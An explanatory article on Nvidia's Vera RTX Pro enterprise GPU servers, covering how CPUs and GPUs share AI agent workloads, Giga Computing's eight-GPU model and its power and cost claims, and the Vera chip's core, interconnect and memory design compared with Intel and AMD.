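# Nvidia's Vera RTX Pro servers and the challenge to Intel and AMD in enterprise AI

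## Enterprise GPU servers and the CPUs inside them

On 1 December 2026, at its GTC event in Washington, D.C., Nvidia announced the Vera RTX Pro servers, a line of GPU servers for ordinary company data centers. They run on Nvidia's own CPU, Vera. Nvidia's earlier RTX Pro servers used CPUs from Intel and AMD, as Martin reported in *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (2026) in the trade magazine CRN.

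### What each chip does

A CPU, or central processing unit, is a computer's general-purpose processor. It has a fairly small number of fast, complex cores (Vera has 88), each running its own program, and it is good at running code that branches, waits and jumps around in memory. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of much simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. The RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, the GPU in the first RTX Pro servers, has more than 24,000 of these units, according to CRN's *Nvidia Makes Big AI Enterprise Push With New RTX Pro Servers* (2025). Nvidia calls them "CUDA cores", but each is much simpler than a CPU core, so the two counts aren't comparable. GPUs are used to run large AI models because the work consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers.

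The CPU does nearly everything else. It runs the operating system, reads data from disks and the network, prepares that data, copies it into the GPUs' memory and issues the commands that start each computation on the GPUs. Engineers call a CPU in this role the host. The CPU also runs programs that nobody has rewritten for a GPU, such as most databases, compilers and business software.

Before a language model can process text, a program running on the server's CPU has to cut it into numbered fragments called tokens. This step is often trivial, but a slow CPU can leave an expensive GPU idle. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which the step took up to 49 percent of the wait for the first token of an answer. The GPU in that case could reuse stored work from earlier prompts, so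 it had less to compute and the CPU's share of the wait was larger.

### x86 and Arm

An instruction set is the list of basic operations a CPU can carry out, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another instruction if a result is zero, and the binary code for each one. Programmers usually write in a language such as C++ or Rust, and a program called a compiler translates what they write into the codes of one particular instruction set.

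Intel and AMD CPUs use the x86 instruction set, while Vera uses Arm's. Arm licenses its technology to chipmakers, and almost every mobile phone runs its instructions. A program compiled for x86 does not run directly on an Arm chip because the same bytes stand for different operations, or for none. An x86 instruction can also be one to fifteen bytes long, while a standard 64-bit Arm instruction is always four, so an Arm CPU would divide an x86 program into instructions at the wrong places.

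Anyone with a program's source code can recompile it for Arm and then test it. An emulator can translate x86 code while the program runs, but this makes it slower. Programs in languages like Python mostly move without trouble, because the CPU runs an interpreter that reads the script. The interpreter and any add-on packages with compiled parts do need Arm versions. GPU code is largely unaffected, since the GPU has its own instruction set, which is the same whichever CPU it is paired with. Commercial products that come only in an x86 version are harder to move, because the customer can't recompile them and has to use an emulator or wait for the vendor to release an Arm version.

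Arm's two main types of license let a chipmaker use a core designed by Arm or design its own core that runs Arm's instructions. Nvidia used an Arm-designed core in Grace, its previous data-center CPU, and designed its own for Vera.

### One agent task, step by step

Nvidia markets the new servers for AI agents, which use the GPU and the CPU in turn. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps and calls tools, such as a database or a search engine. An analyst at a retailer might, for example, ask an agent why last month's sales report shows the wrong total. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle of steps and tool calls for the company's coding agent, and most other agents follow much the same pattern.

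1. A control program on the CPU assembles a prompt from the analyst's question, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. It turns the prompt into tokens and passes them to the GPU.
2. The GPU runs the model, which produces its output one token after another. The output contains some reasoning and then a request for a tool call: run this short Python script, which adds up the invoices.
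3. The control program hands the script to a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do little harm. The CPU runs the script there. The GPU has no part in this and can serve other users meanwhile, if there are any.
4. The control program appends the script's result to the prompt.
5. The GPU runs the model again on the longer prompt. The result shows forty invoices counted twice, so the model requests another script to find out where the duplicates came from, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer for the analyst instead of a tool call.

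A single request can go through this loop many times. OpenAI notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user, so the time each call takes adds up.

That time varies widely. *SAGA* (2026), a paper on scheduling agents across GPU clusters, gives figures from production systems. Half of all code executions finished within 180 milliseconds, but one in a hundred took 28 seconds or more, which is longer than a hundred executions at the median pace (18 seconds). Calls to websites and outside services had a higher median of 850 milliseconds, though much of that is presumably spent waiting for remote computers, which a faster local CPU would not shorten.

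Whole tasks show the same spread. Adiletta and colleagues replayed 39 recorded command-line tasks on an Intel desktop CPU. Excluding GPU time, the median task took about 11 seconds and the slowest few took about 90 seconds. The share of total running time this represents depends on the job. In the benchmarks of *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model took 71 to 98 percent of the running time, whereas *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found that tool work on the CPU took up to 88 percent in tool-heavy tasks.

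The five steps don't all have to happen in one machine. A large AI company can run its models on racks of GPUs and its sandboxes on separate racks that contain only CPUs. In an enterprise GPU server, the same CPU may well both host the GPUs and run the agents' scripts.

### Air-cooled servers and rack-scale systems

An enterprise server is a flat metal box that slides into a standard rack. Its height is measured in rack units (U) of 1.75 inches, so a 2U server is 3.5 inches tall and a 4U server is 7 inches tall. Fans cool it with air, and a company can buy one at a time and install it among its other servers.

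TechPowerUp's *Giga Computing Unveils New NVIDIA Vera RTX PRO Server*, which reproduces a manufacturer's press release, describes one of the larger servers. It is 4U high, with ten fans and four 3,200-watt power supplies. The supplies are redundant, meaning the server keeps running if one fails, so it must draw less than the 12.8 kilowatts that all four could deliver. That is a lot of power for one server, but some existing server rooms can handle it.

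A customer buys a rack-scale system as one machine, with liquid piped to the chips to cool them. Nvidia's flagship, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs. A related product without GPUs holds 256 liquid-cooled Vera chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils details of new 88-core Vera CPUs* reports Nvidia's figure of 22,500 independent environments running on it at once, doing the sandbox work of step 3. The building needs plumbing and an electrical supply to match. Writing about the previous generation of these racks, CRN Asia's *Nvidia channel chief calls RTX Pro Servers its ‘largest scale-out opportunity’* named Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon as the sort of customer willing to pay for that. Most enterprises already have a data center with fixed limits on space, cooling and power, and Martin says these limits make air-cooled servers a better fit for them.

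The two kinds of machine also differ in how the CPU and GPU connect. In the NVL72, each Vera CPU links directly to two GPUs and shares memory with them (Nvidia, 2026), so a customer who wants that rack gets Nvidia's CPU with it. The RTX Pro 6000 plugs into PCIe, the industry's standard expansion slot, and server makers can pair it with any CPU that supports enough of these slots. Vera therefore has to compete for a place in enterprise servers, where Intel and AMD could keep a share of Nvidia's boom.

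### The RTX Pro servers of 2025

Nvidia introduced the RTX Pro servers at the Computex trade show in Taipei on 19 May 2025. In its release, Nvidia (2025) described a "trillion-dollar" transition of company computing to AI. Nvidia supplies the GPUs, the network chips and the specification, and manufacturers such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Cisco build and sell most of the servers. The first ones used x86 CPUs and up to eight RTX Pro 6000 cards, each with 96 GB of memory, twice as much as its 2023 predecessor. By August 2025 customers could order 4U models with eight GPUs, and Nvidia promised that 2U models would follow. Futurum Group's *Is NVIDIA’s RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell the Tipping Point for Enterprise AI* gives Dell's PowerEdge R7725, with two GPUs, as an example of a 2U model.

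Craig Weinstein runs Nvidia's channel business in the Americas, working with the resellers and integrators that sell servers to many companies. In the interview with CRN Asia, he called the RTX Pro line the "largest scale-out opportunity" in nearly ten years at the company. Scaling out means adding capacity with more separate machines rather than building one very large one. Weinstein argued that many enterprises still ran servers without GPUs, that those servers were coming due for replacement after the pandemic, and that the new ones could go into the same rooms and use the same power supply. Nvidia estimated that the business would be worth billions of dollars to its partners. Anne Hecht, who handled enterprise AI at Nvidia, said the target was the world's 3,000 largest companies.

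Hecht also reported that a 2U server with two of the GPUs did on average 45 times the work of a 2U server without any, across tests in data analytics, simulation, rendering and video processing. The figure measures what GPUs add on jobs that suit them, but it doesn't help a buyer choose which CPU to put beside them. Buyers weren't asking that in 2025, since Intel and AMD supplied the CPUs for both kinds of server.

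Intel and AMD could still lose CPU sales. Hecht suggested that a customer might go from a few hundred servers to a handful, which would also eliminate the CPUs in the servers it removed. Bob Venero, who heads the Nvidia partner Future Tech Enterprise, saw a "tremendous opportunity" but thought some workloads would stay on CPUs and customers would have to weigh the cost, power and cooling of each option. A director at another partner, who spoke anonymously, saw the strategy as partly defensive. In the director's view, companies were starting to run AI models on CPUs alone, and Nvidia wanted its GPUs and software in those servers before the practice spread. In both partners' accounts, the RTX Pro server competed with servers that had no GPU, and an Intel or AMD host CPU was part of the product.

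### From Grace to Vera

By then Nvidia already had its own server CPU, Grace. heise online's *Nvidia aims to become the largest processor provider* describes it as the company's first attempt at one, and ITdaily's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin (again)* (2026) says it served as host in two generations of Nvidia's AI systems, Hopper and Blackwell. Nvidia had shipped nearly 2.5 million Grace chips by the end of May 2026, according to a company press release (Nvidia, 2026). In July 2026 Ian Buck, who leads Nvidia's data-center computing business, disclosed that it had also shipped "hundreds of thousands" of standalone Grace servers, as reported in *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'* (Roach, 2026) and *NVIDIA Aiming To Produce Up To 1000 Vera Racks Per Day* (Mujtaba, 2026). The standalone share of Grace shipments can't be calculated from these figures, because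 one counts chips and the other counts servers, which may hold more than one chip. They do show that customers had bought Nvidia CPUs in quantity, and not only as hosts for its GPUs. Nvidia launched Grace's successor, Vera, on 16 March 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). Its first recipients that May were Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Oracle, and Amazon's cloud division followed in August. Martin writes that until December Vera had come only in rack-scale systems, which is slightly too narrow. Nvidia had promised air-cooled servers with two Vera chips for the autumn, and *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026) reported tests of a local Vera server in October, when Oracle's cloud customers could already rent the chip. Enterprises still could not buy Vera in a standard server alongside RTX Pro GPUs.

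## What Nvidia and its partners announced

Martin lists four kinds of Nvidia chip in a Vera RTX Pro server: Vera CPUs, RTX Pro Blackwell Server Edition GPUs, ConnectX-9 SuperNICs and BlueField-4 DPUs. A SuperNIC is a network card built for the heavy traffic between GPUs in different servers. A DPU, or data processing unit, is a small computer on its own card that does networking, storage and security work the main CPU would otherwise have to do. The x86 versions could already contain Nvidia's GPUs, network cards and DPUs, so the CPU was the last large processor from another company.

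The servers will come in standard heights, including 2U and 4U, with two or eight GPUs each. Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and others are due to sell Nvidia-validated versions in the first half of 2027. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, in *輝達強化AI代理人效能與資安發表新伺服器，特定應用效能最高達200倍* (2026), identifies the GPU as the RTX Pro 6000, the card used in the first RTX Pro servers in 2025. Vera and x86 models will therefore often have identical GPUs but differ in their CPUs, memory and network chips.

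Neither Martin nor Liberty Times gives a price, or a model name for any of the four big manufacturers' machines. Giga Computing, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese hardware maker GIGABYTE, showed a specific model at the event, also without a price. The nearest thing to a public price is a remark about a different Vera server, which HPE announced in June. Burke (2026) reported in *HPE's Big Nvidia Vera CPU Bet* that John Carter, who runs HPE's mainstream server business, promised a price in the usual range for an enterprise server. Carter distinguished that server from "a massive eight-GPU cluster" that only the largest customers could afford, so his promise can't be assumed to apply to the bigger of the new machines.

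### Moving an agent's tools onto the GPU

Nvidia announced the server together with software for AI agents. Nvidia (2026) described the common aim as speeding up the tools that agents use, which is a different job from running the model. In the example of the retailer's sales report, the GPU ran the model and the CPU ran the script that added up the invoices. Nvidia's CUDA-X libraries let such a script pass the arithmetic to a GPU, though the CPU still starts the script, reads the invoices from disk and sends them to the GPU. For a few thousand invoices, this would probably take longer than adding them up on the CPU, but for hundreds of millions of rows the GPU could save a lot of time.

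An agent also has to know that these libraries exist and how to call them. Nvidia therefore publishes "agent skills", written instructions for using particular tools, through ChatGPT, Claude, Cursor and other platforms. Nvidia says the skills improve accuracy by 60 percent, but Liberty Times noted that the company hadn't explained the test conditions in detail. Nvidia's headline claim for the server is that it runs programs that use CUDA-X up to 200 times as fast as an x86 server without GPUs.

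Nvidia also extended OpenShell, its open-source software for running agents securely in sandboxes. Companies can use it to control which files an agent opens, which tools it calls and which network connections it makes, all from outside the agent's environment. Anthropic is working with Nvidia to build OpenShell into the self-hosted version of its Claude Managed Agents.

This plan slightly weakens the case for Vera, because moving more of an agent's tool work to the GPU leaves less for any CPU. According to Martin, Nvidia says the GPUs handle graphics and heavy computation while Vera runs the agent's application, coordinates the steps and moves the data.

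### Giga Computing's eight-GPU server

Giga Computing showed the XV45-VC0-AS1, a 4U air-cooled server based on MGX, Nvidia's modular reference design. The release on TechPowerUp describes its parts in some detail.

One module holds two Vera CPUs, with a total of 176 cores and 352 threads. A link connects the two CPUs at up to 900 gigabytes per second.

**Memory.** Sixteen slots hold up to 3 terabytes, or 1.5 terabytes per CPU, with 192 gigabytes on each module. The modules are small replaceable boards called SOCAMMs, which carry LPDDR5X, a low-power memory also used in phones and laptops. Most servers use DDR5 memory on longer boards. heise online's *Nvidia attacks AMD and Intel with ARM server processor Vera* gives a transfer rate of around 1.2 terabytes per second for each CPU, using eight modules.

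Each server holds up to eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, each with 96 gigabytes of memory. Eight cards provide 768 gigabytes in total, enough to hold a language model with 500 billion parameters at one byte per parameter, with room left for the data of requests in progress. The model would have to be split across several cards, which would exchange intermediate results as they work.

The server has eight network ports, one for each GPU, and each runs at up to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. At full speed, a port could fill its GPU's memory in about two seconds. The ConnectX-9 hardware also contains a switch for the cards' PCIe connections.

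**Storage.** Eight bays at the server's front take slim flash drives, which a technician can replace while the server is running.

Giga Computing lists a BlueField-3 DPU, which doesn't match Nvidia's own description. Martin lists the newer BlueField-4 for the whole line, and in March Nvidia promised it across all Vera configurations. Giga Computing may have kept the older card from an existing design, or the release may contain a mistake. The model may also change before it goes on sale, so a buyer who wants BlueField-4 would have to ask which DPU is included.

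Much of the machine seems to be based on an existing design. Giga Computing already sells an Intel version, the XL44-SX2-AAS1, which is also a 4U MGX server. GIGABYTE's *XL44 SX2 AAS1* lists strikingly similar specifications, with eight RTX Pro 6000 cards, eight 400-gigabit-per-second network ports, a BlueField-3 and four 3,200-watt power supplies. The Intel model has two Xeon 6 processors and 32 DDR5 memory slots, according to GIGABYTE's *Giga Computing Announces Worldwide Availability of Its NVIDIA RTX PRO Server*, and it uses the older ConnectX-8 network chips. So the manufacturer has changed the CPUs, memory, network chips and type of drive, and kept most of the rest.

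In the Intel model, the GPUs connect through the ConnectX-8 switch board, which also holds the network ports, so data can travel between a GPU and the network without first passing through the CPU's memory. The Vera model has the same kind of switch board. This design takes some load off the host CPU in both machines, so a faster CPU makes less difference to that traffic.

### How much power it needs

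GIGABYTE describes the Intel model's four power supplies as "3+1", meaning three carry the load and the fourth is a spare. If the Vera model works the same way, its usable power is limited to 9.6 kilowatts, three quarters of the four supplies' combined capacity.

Nvidia gives Vera a configurable power rating of 250 to 450 watts, so two chips need 500 to 900 watts. An RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition card can draw up to 600 watts, so eight can draw up to 4,800 watts. At the highest settings, the CPUs and GPUs together draw 5.7 kilowatts, and the two Vera chips account for about 16 percent of that.

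The network hardware, DPU, drives and fans come on top of that. Two power supplies would leave only 700 watts for all of them, which looks tight with ten fans and eight fast network ports, while three would leave nearly 4 kilowatts. A fully loaded machine might draw 6 to 8 kilowatts, though this is a rough estimate and Giga Computing hasn't published a measured figure.

### The claim of double the value per GPU

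Giga Computing advertises "2x greater CapEx efficiency per GPU" for the eight-GPU design, compared with a two-GPU configuration. CapEx, or capital expenditure, here means the purchase price of the server. The company says the eight-GPU design spreads the cost of memory and other components across more GPUs, but it gives no prices or calculation.

The simplest reading is that the purchase price per GPU falls by half. The arithmetic that follows is not Giga Computing's, but it gives the prices at which that would be true. Let *g* be the price of one GPU and *S* the cost of everything else in the server, and suppose that *S* is the same in both machines. Each GPU in the two-GPU server then costs *S*/2 + *g*, counting its share of the other parts. In the eight-GPU server it costs *S*/8 + *g*. The claim holds if

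*S*/2 + *g* = 2(*S*/8 + *g*)

*S*/2 + *g* = *S*/4 + 2*g*

*S* = 4*g*

For the advantage to be twofold, the rest of the server has to cost as much as four GPUs. A two-GPU server would then cost as much as six GPUs, with two thirds of that going to the other parts, and an eight-GPU server would cost as much as twelve. If the other parts cost only as much as two GPUs, the advantage falls to 1.6, and if they cost as much as one, it falls to 1.33.

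The other parts might cost that much, but the claim depends on the server's configuration, which Giga Computing hasn't specified. Those parts include two CPUs and up to 3 terabytes of memory, and Burke wrote in June that customers were facing rising memory prices. A server with every memory slot filled might reach that cost, while one with a modest amount of memory would be less likely to.

Assuming that *S* is the same in both machines is also generous, because eight GPUs need a bigger chassis, more power and more network ports than two. If these add a quarter to the cost of the non-GPU parts, those parts must cost as much as 5.3 GPUs in the two-GPU server before the eight-GPU server halves the price per GPU.

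Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer ARS-222GL-NR* describes a 2U machine with two Vera CPUs and room for four RTX Pro 6000 cards. If the rest of the server costs as much as four GPUs in both machines, the total cost per GPU is twice the price of a GPU in the four-GPU server and 1.5 times the price in the eight-GPU one, a saving of a quarter. Two of the Supermicro machines would fit eight GPUs into the same 4U of rack space as the eight-GPU server, but with four Vera CPUs instead of two.

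The extra CPUs might be worth paying for. Each GPU in the XV45-VC0-AS1 has 22 Vera cores and 384 gigabytes of system memory, compared with 88 cores and 1.5 terabytes in a two-GPU server with the same pair of CPUs. Giga Computing's saving comes largely from buying less CPU capacity per GPU, and a company whose agents run a lot of code in sandboxes might have to add some of that capacity in separate servers.

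None of this favors Vera over x86, because the Intel-based XL44-SX2-AAS1 gets the same kind of saving by spreading two CPUs and their memory over eight GPUs. The relevant comparison for Intel and AMD is the difference in *S* between the two eight-GPU machines, which nobody can calculate until the Vera model has a price.

Nvidia gives manufacturers little room to save money on the CPU. Chris Marriott, a vice president in its enterprise business, told Burke that the company was offering a single 88-core Vera rather than thirty or so versions. A manufacturer can install one or two Vera chips, but a buyer who wants a small, cheap host for a couple of GPUs has to choose x86.

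### Vera servers before December

Manufacturers had been announcing air-cooled Vera servers since the day the chip launched, although Martin described it as a rack-only product. On 16 March, Supermicro (2026) presented a 2U server that holds up to six RTX Pro 4500 cards. The RTX Pro 4500 is a smaller GPU that fills one slot, while the RTX Pro 6000 fills two. The server is presumably the ARS-222GL-NR, which has the same height and six-card limit. A Supermicro datasheet for RTX Pro GPUs lists that model alongside servers with Intel CPUs as another option for the same cards.

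At the end of May, Nvidia named Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro as the large manufacturers that would sell standalone Vera servers. In June, HPE announced the ProLiant Compute DL394 Gen12, intended for HPE Private Cloud AI, its packaged AI system for companies that want to keep the hardware in-house. Customers manage the server with iLO, the remote-control system used in HPE's other ProLiant servers.

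Two more models came in October. The Russian trade site ServerNews' *Сервер ASUS XA P2N-E2 для агентного ИИ оснащён двумя чипами NVIDIA Vera* (2026) describes the ASUS XA P2N-E2, a 2U server with two Vera CPUs, four 2,000-watt power supplies and slots for two double-width GPUs. The server weighs about 40 kilograms and is designed for the RTX Pro Blackwell family. Dell's air-cooled PowerEdge R8822 also has two Vera CPUs, fits a standard 19-inch rack and takes up to four double-width GPUs, according to ServerNews' *Dell представила системы на NVIDIA Vera и первую стойку для инференса* (2026).

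| Server | Height | Most GPUs | Announced | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro ARS-222GL-NR | 2U | Four RTX Pro 6000 or six RTX Pro 4500 | March 2026 | No date found |
| HPE ProLiant DL394 Gen12 | Not stated | Not stated | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| ASUS XA P2N-E2 | 2U | Two double-width | October 2026 | No date found |
| Dell PowerEdge R8822 | Not stated | Four double-width | October 2026 | October 2026 |
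| Giga Computing XV45-VC0-AS1 | 4U | Eight RTX Pro 6000 | December 2026 | First half of 2027 for the line as a whole |

It is harder to establish which of these servers had reached customers by December. The firmest date is for Dell's R8822, which ServerNews reported on 23 October would go on sale that month. HPE had promised only the autumn. There is no confirmation that either company delivered on time. Supermicro's datasheet shows that the company was marketing its server, but not that it was shipping it.

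Martin may therefore be right about deliveries, but the description of Vera as a rack-only product was out of date. Dell expected its air-cooled R8822 months before its liquid-cooled rack of 256 Vera CPUs, which was due in the first quarter of 2027. If Dell kept to that schedule, the claim that enterprises could not buy Vera in a standard GPU server before Nvidia's announcement is also too strong.

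The eight-GPU machine is the clearest novelty in December, since none of the earlier models with a known limit takes more than four cards of the RTX Pro 6000's size. The 4U x86 servers on sale since 2025 also hold eight, so Vera can now compete for larger RTX Pro orders as well as smaller ones. Cisco, which wasn't among the manufacturers Nvidia named in May, is also new, and it sells to the kind of established companies that Nvidia wants to reach.

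The two-GPU version is more familiar, since ASUS's October server already had two Vera CPUs, two slots for RTX Pro cards, a 2U case and Nvidia's MGX design, along with slots for network cards and a DPU. Nvidia added a place in the RTX Pro line and its own validation. Validation may matter to a cautious IT department, because it means that Nvidia has approved the configuration and that several manufacturers sell it in much the same form. Dell and ASUS might bring their existing models into the new line, in which case part of the wait until 2027 would be for Nvidia's approval rather than new hardware.

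## Nvidia's case for its own CPU

Companies could already buy RTX Pro servers with Intel or AMD CPUs, so Nvidia has to give them a reason to choose Vera. Its technical argument is that AI agents need a CPU whose cores are fast and stay fast when all are busy. Its commercial argument is that customers are better off if one company supplies and tests the main chips and software together. Nvidia made the technical argument in a July 2026 white paper, whose text appears in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*. It presented the design again in August at Hot Chips, a yearly chip design conference, which ServeTheHome covered in *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026*.

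### Why the speed of a single core matters

Nvidia's argument starts with the time a model spends waiting for tool calls, which may number in the hundreds per session, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Performance Claims And Olympus Core Architecture Revealed*. Extra cores let a server run more agents at once, but they don't shorten an agent's wait for an ordinary Python script, which runs on one core. A script that takes six seconds on an 88-core chip also takes six seconds on a 192-core chip with cores of the same speed.

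An agent can also start several jobs at once, such as tests of ten parts of a program, and the model may then have to wait for the slowest one. XPU.pub's *Nvidia Vera’s High-Bandwidth Architecture Targets the Agentic-AI Era*, an independent analysis, treats this delay as central to Nvidia's reasoning. A similar delay occurs in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many tasks and a program scores each attempt. Slow attempts delay the scores needed for the next round of training.

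Rare delays matter more than they might seem to. Suppose that one tool call in a hundred runs into a long delay, and that the delays are independent of one another. The chance that a task with 100 calls meets at least one is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. With 300 calls it is 95 percent. A CPU with a good average speed can therefore still hold up most long tasks, which is why Nvidia lists predictable timing as a requirement of its own, next to single-core speed.

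Nvidia also prefers to judge a CPU by how fast one core runs while all the others are working. Cores on the same chip share cache (small, fast memory) and the connection to main memory. They share a power budget too, so the chip often has to lower its clock rate when all of them are active. At Hot Chips, Nvidia argued that the business of renting out cores had pushed server CPUs toward large numbers of weaker cores.

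That test is reasonable for a server that runs dozens of agents at once. It also suits Vera, which divides its power and memory bandwidth among 88 cores rather than 128 or 192. A buyer who cares mainly about a server's total throughput would choose a different test.

### How an Olympus core avoids waiting

A core's speed is the number of instructions it completes per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. Nvidia concentrated on instructions per cycle, and says Vera's Olympus core completes 1.5 times as many as the core in Grace. A higher clock rate uses a lot of power and is hard to sustain with every core active. Nvidia hasn't published Vera's clock rate, but XPU.pub guesses about 3.6 gigahertz, while AMD's fastest Turin models reach 5.0.

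Much of the design is meant to keep the core busy. Programs constantly choose between paths, doing one thing if an invoice is unpaid and another if it is paid. A core starts instructions well before it has finished earlier ones, so it has to predict which path the program will take. If the prediction is wrong, the core discards the work it has done on that path. Olympus has a "neural" branch predictor, a circuit that learns patterns from the program's earlier choices. Nvidia says the core can follow two jumps to new places in the code every cycle without pausing.

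The core then decodes up to ten instructions per cycle. Arm's fixed instruction length makes it easy to find where each one begins. Zen 5, the core in AMD's Turin chips, has four decoders for each of its two threads, which XPU.pub attributes to the irregular x86 instruction set. Zen 5 partly compensates by storing about 6,000 decoded operations, and each thread can take six of them per cycle. Compilers and similar programs may jump around in their code too much to benefit from this.

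Waiting for memory is often the longest delay, since a single read from main memory can take hundreds of cycles. CPUs try to fetch data before a program needs it, which is easy if the program reads a list from start to finish. It is harder if the program reads a customer number from one list and uses it to find a record in another, because the second address depends on the result of the first read. Olympus has a circuit called the graph prefetcher that learns the connection between the two lists and fetches the records early. ServeTheHome says in *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA's Vera CPU* that it knows of nothing similar from AMD or Intel. Olympus can also predict the result of a calculation that usually comes out the same, continue with that result, and check it afterwards.

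These circuits and each core's 2 megabytes of private cache take up space on the chip, so fewer cores fit. In Nvidia's own July test, each Vera core did about 1.5 times the work of a core in AMD's 128-core Turin chip, but Vera has only 0.69 times as many cores, so the two chips did almost the same total work (1.5 × 0.69 ≈ 1.03).

The core is also less unusual than Nvidia's description may suggest. ServeTheHome found its overall layout close to that of other high-end CPUs, and Arm's own Neoverse V3 core also decodes ten instructions per cycle. In XPU.pub's view, Vera differs from other CPUs more in its connections, within the chip and to memory and other chips, than in its cores.

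### Two threads that don't compete

A core is often briefly idle while it waits for data. Multithreading lets it work on a second stream of instructions, or thread, in the meantime. In the usual form, the two threads share many of the core's resources, and a busy thread can take what the other needs. Engineers call this the "noisy neighbor" problem, and it makes the same script run quickly one moment and slowly the next.

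Vera divides much of each core between its two threads in advance, an approach Nvidia calls spatial multithreading. ServeTheHome points out that the core's execution units all come in multiples of two, which makes them easy to split. Nvidia expects a sandbox to run its main program in one thread and housekeeping, such as logging and network traffic, in the other. Housekeeping then interrupts the main program less often, and a burst of network traffic takes fewer of the core's resources away from it.

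A fixed division wastes capacity if one thread has little to do and the other can't borrow its share. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* found it unclear whether an Olympus thread can borrow the other's unused share. According to ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips, spatial multithreading performs as well overall as traditional multithreading. AMD's Zen 5 also reserves its decoders for particular threads, so the two companies' designs differ in degree.

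Two demanding programs on the same core still have to share it, so Vera's 176 threads are not equivalent to 176 fast cores. Nvidia says a rack of 256 Vera chips can run 22,500 environments, or about one per core (256 × 88 = 22,528). This fits the idea that each core's second thread is mostly for housekeeping.

### One die for all the cores

All 88 of Vera's cores sit on one die, a single piece of silicon, along with 164 megabytes of shared cache. AMD's server CPUs spread their cores over many small dies, called chiplets, with perhaps eight cores on each. A central die connects the chiplets to one another and to memory.

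The difference shows when two cores work on the same data. If one core has just changed a value, another core that needs it has to get the new version from the first. On an AMD chip this is quick when both cores are on the same die. Otherwise the request has to cross the central die to reach another, and the answer has to come back the same way. The delay therefore depends on which cores the operating system chose. On Vera, the request always stays on one die. Distant cores still take a little longer to reach than neighboring ones, but the delay varies much less.

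Nvidia reports that latency between Vera's cores is up to 50 percent lower than on a competing x86 CPU. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD's chip is slightly faster in Nvidia's benchmarks between cores in the same cluster, but Vera is much faster across the whole chip.

The Scalable Coherency Fabric connects the cores, slices of shared cache and memory controllers on Vera's die through a mesh of switching points that can carry 3.4 terabytes per second. "Coherency" means that every core reads the current version of a value even when several caches hold copies of it. The high capacity reduces queues when many cores move data at once. XPU.pub estimates the equivalent figure for AMD's central die at about 563 gigabytes per second, roughly a sixth of Vera's.

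Agents may not need this. XPU.pub argues that the speed of the connection between cores matters only for unusual programs that coordinate many threads, and that most data-heavy programs reach the limit of main memory first. It also doubts that the extra delay between chiplets affects most applications. Nvidia concedes in the white paper that chiplets can work well for cloud customers who rent a few cores at a time. An agent's sandbox also usually needs only a few cores, and it has little reason to exchange data with neighboring sandboxes. A large database that uses the whole chip has more to gain from a fast connection between cores.

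Vera may also save work for companies that run such databases. On a chip with several dies, some memory can be closer to one group of cores than to another, and administrators can have the operating system treat each group as a separate zone. Programs then run best if they stay near their data. Nvidia says a large server with two x86 CPUs can have as many as 32 zones, depending on its configuration, while a server with two Vera chips has two. Carter, the HPE vice president, told Burke that Vera's gains came less from raw speed than from removing this sort of complexity.

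Using a single die limits the number of cores, because chipmaking machines can print only a certain area at once. Vera needed more silicon than that, so Nvidia kept all the cores on one die and moved the memory and input/output circuits to others, for a total of six dies, according to ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips. Vera is thus partly a chiplet design. Data from main memory does cross between dies, but Nvidia's claim to have avoided the delays of chiplets holds for traffic between the cores and their shared cache.

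A manufacturing defect also ruins less silicon when dies are small, and AMD can combine different numbers of them to make both small and very large CPUs. XPU.pub concludes that Vera's 88 cores are too few for cloud companies that want to fit as many virtual machines as possible on each chip.

### Low-power memory

A fast core is of little use if its data arrives late, and all 88 cores draw on the same main memory. Vera connects to eight memory modules, each 128 bits wide, which make up to 9.6 billion transfers per second. There are eight bits in a byte, so the maximum rate is

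8 × 128 × 9.6 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 1.23 trillion bytes per second

Vera has 1.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to Nvidia's specifications, or about 14 gigabytes per second for each core. The 128-core AMD chip in Nvidia's tests has twelve 64-bit memory connections running at 6.4 billion transfers per second, for a total of 614 gigabytes per second, or 4.8 per core. Vera has about twice the total bandwidth and almost three times as much per core.

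The extra bandwidth speeds up jobs that read large amounts of data, such as a query over a big sales table. When every core runs such a job, some cores on a chip with less bandwidth have to wait for data. A script that adds up a few thousand invoices would gain almost nothing, because its data fits in the cache.

Nvidia could have reached a high data rate with the fastest DDR5 modules, but those need more power. Nvidia says the memory for one Vera chip uses 30 to 40 watts, compared with well over 100 watts in many large DDR5 servers and more than 200 watts with the fastest type of module. How much this matters depends on the machine. If low-power memory saves 150 watts per CPU, the two CPUs in Giga Computing's eight-GPU server save 300 watts, about 4 to 5 percent of the server's estimated 6 to 8 kilowatts. A rack of 256 Vera chips would save about 38 kilowatts.

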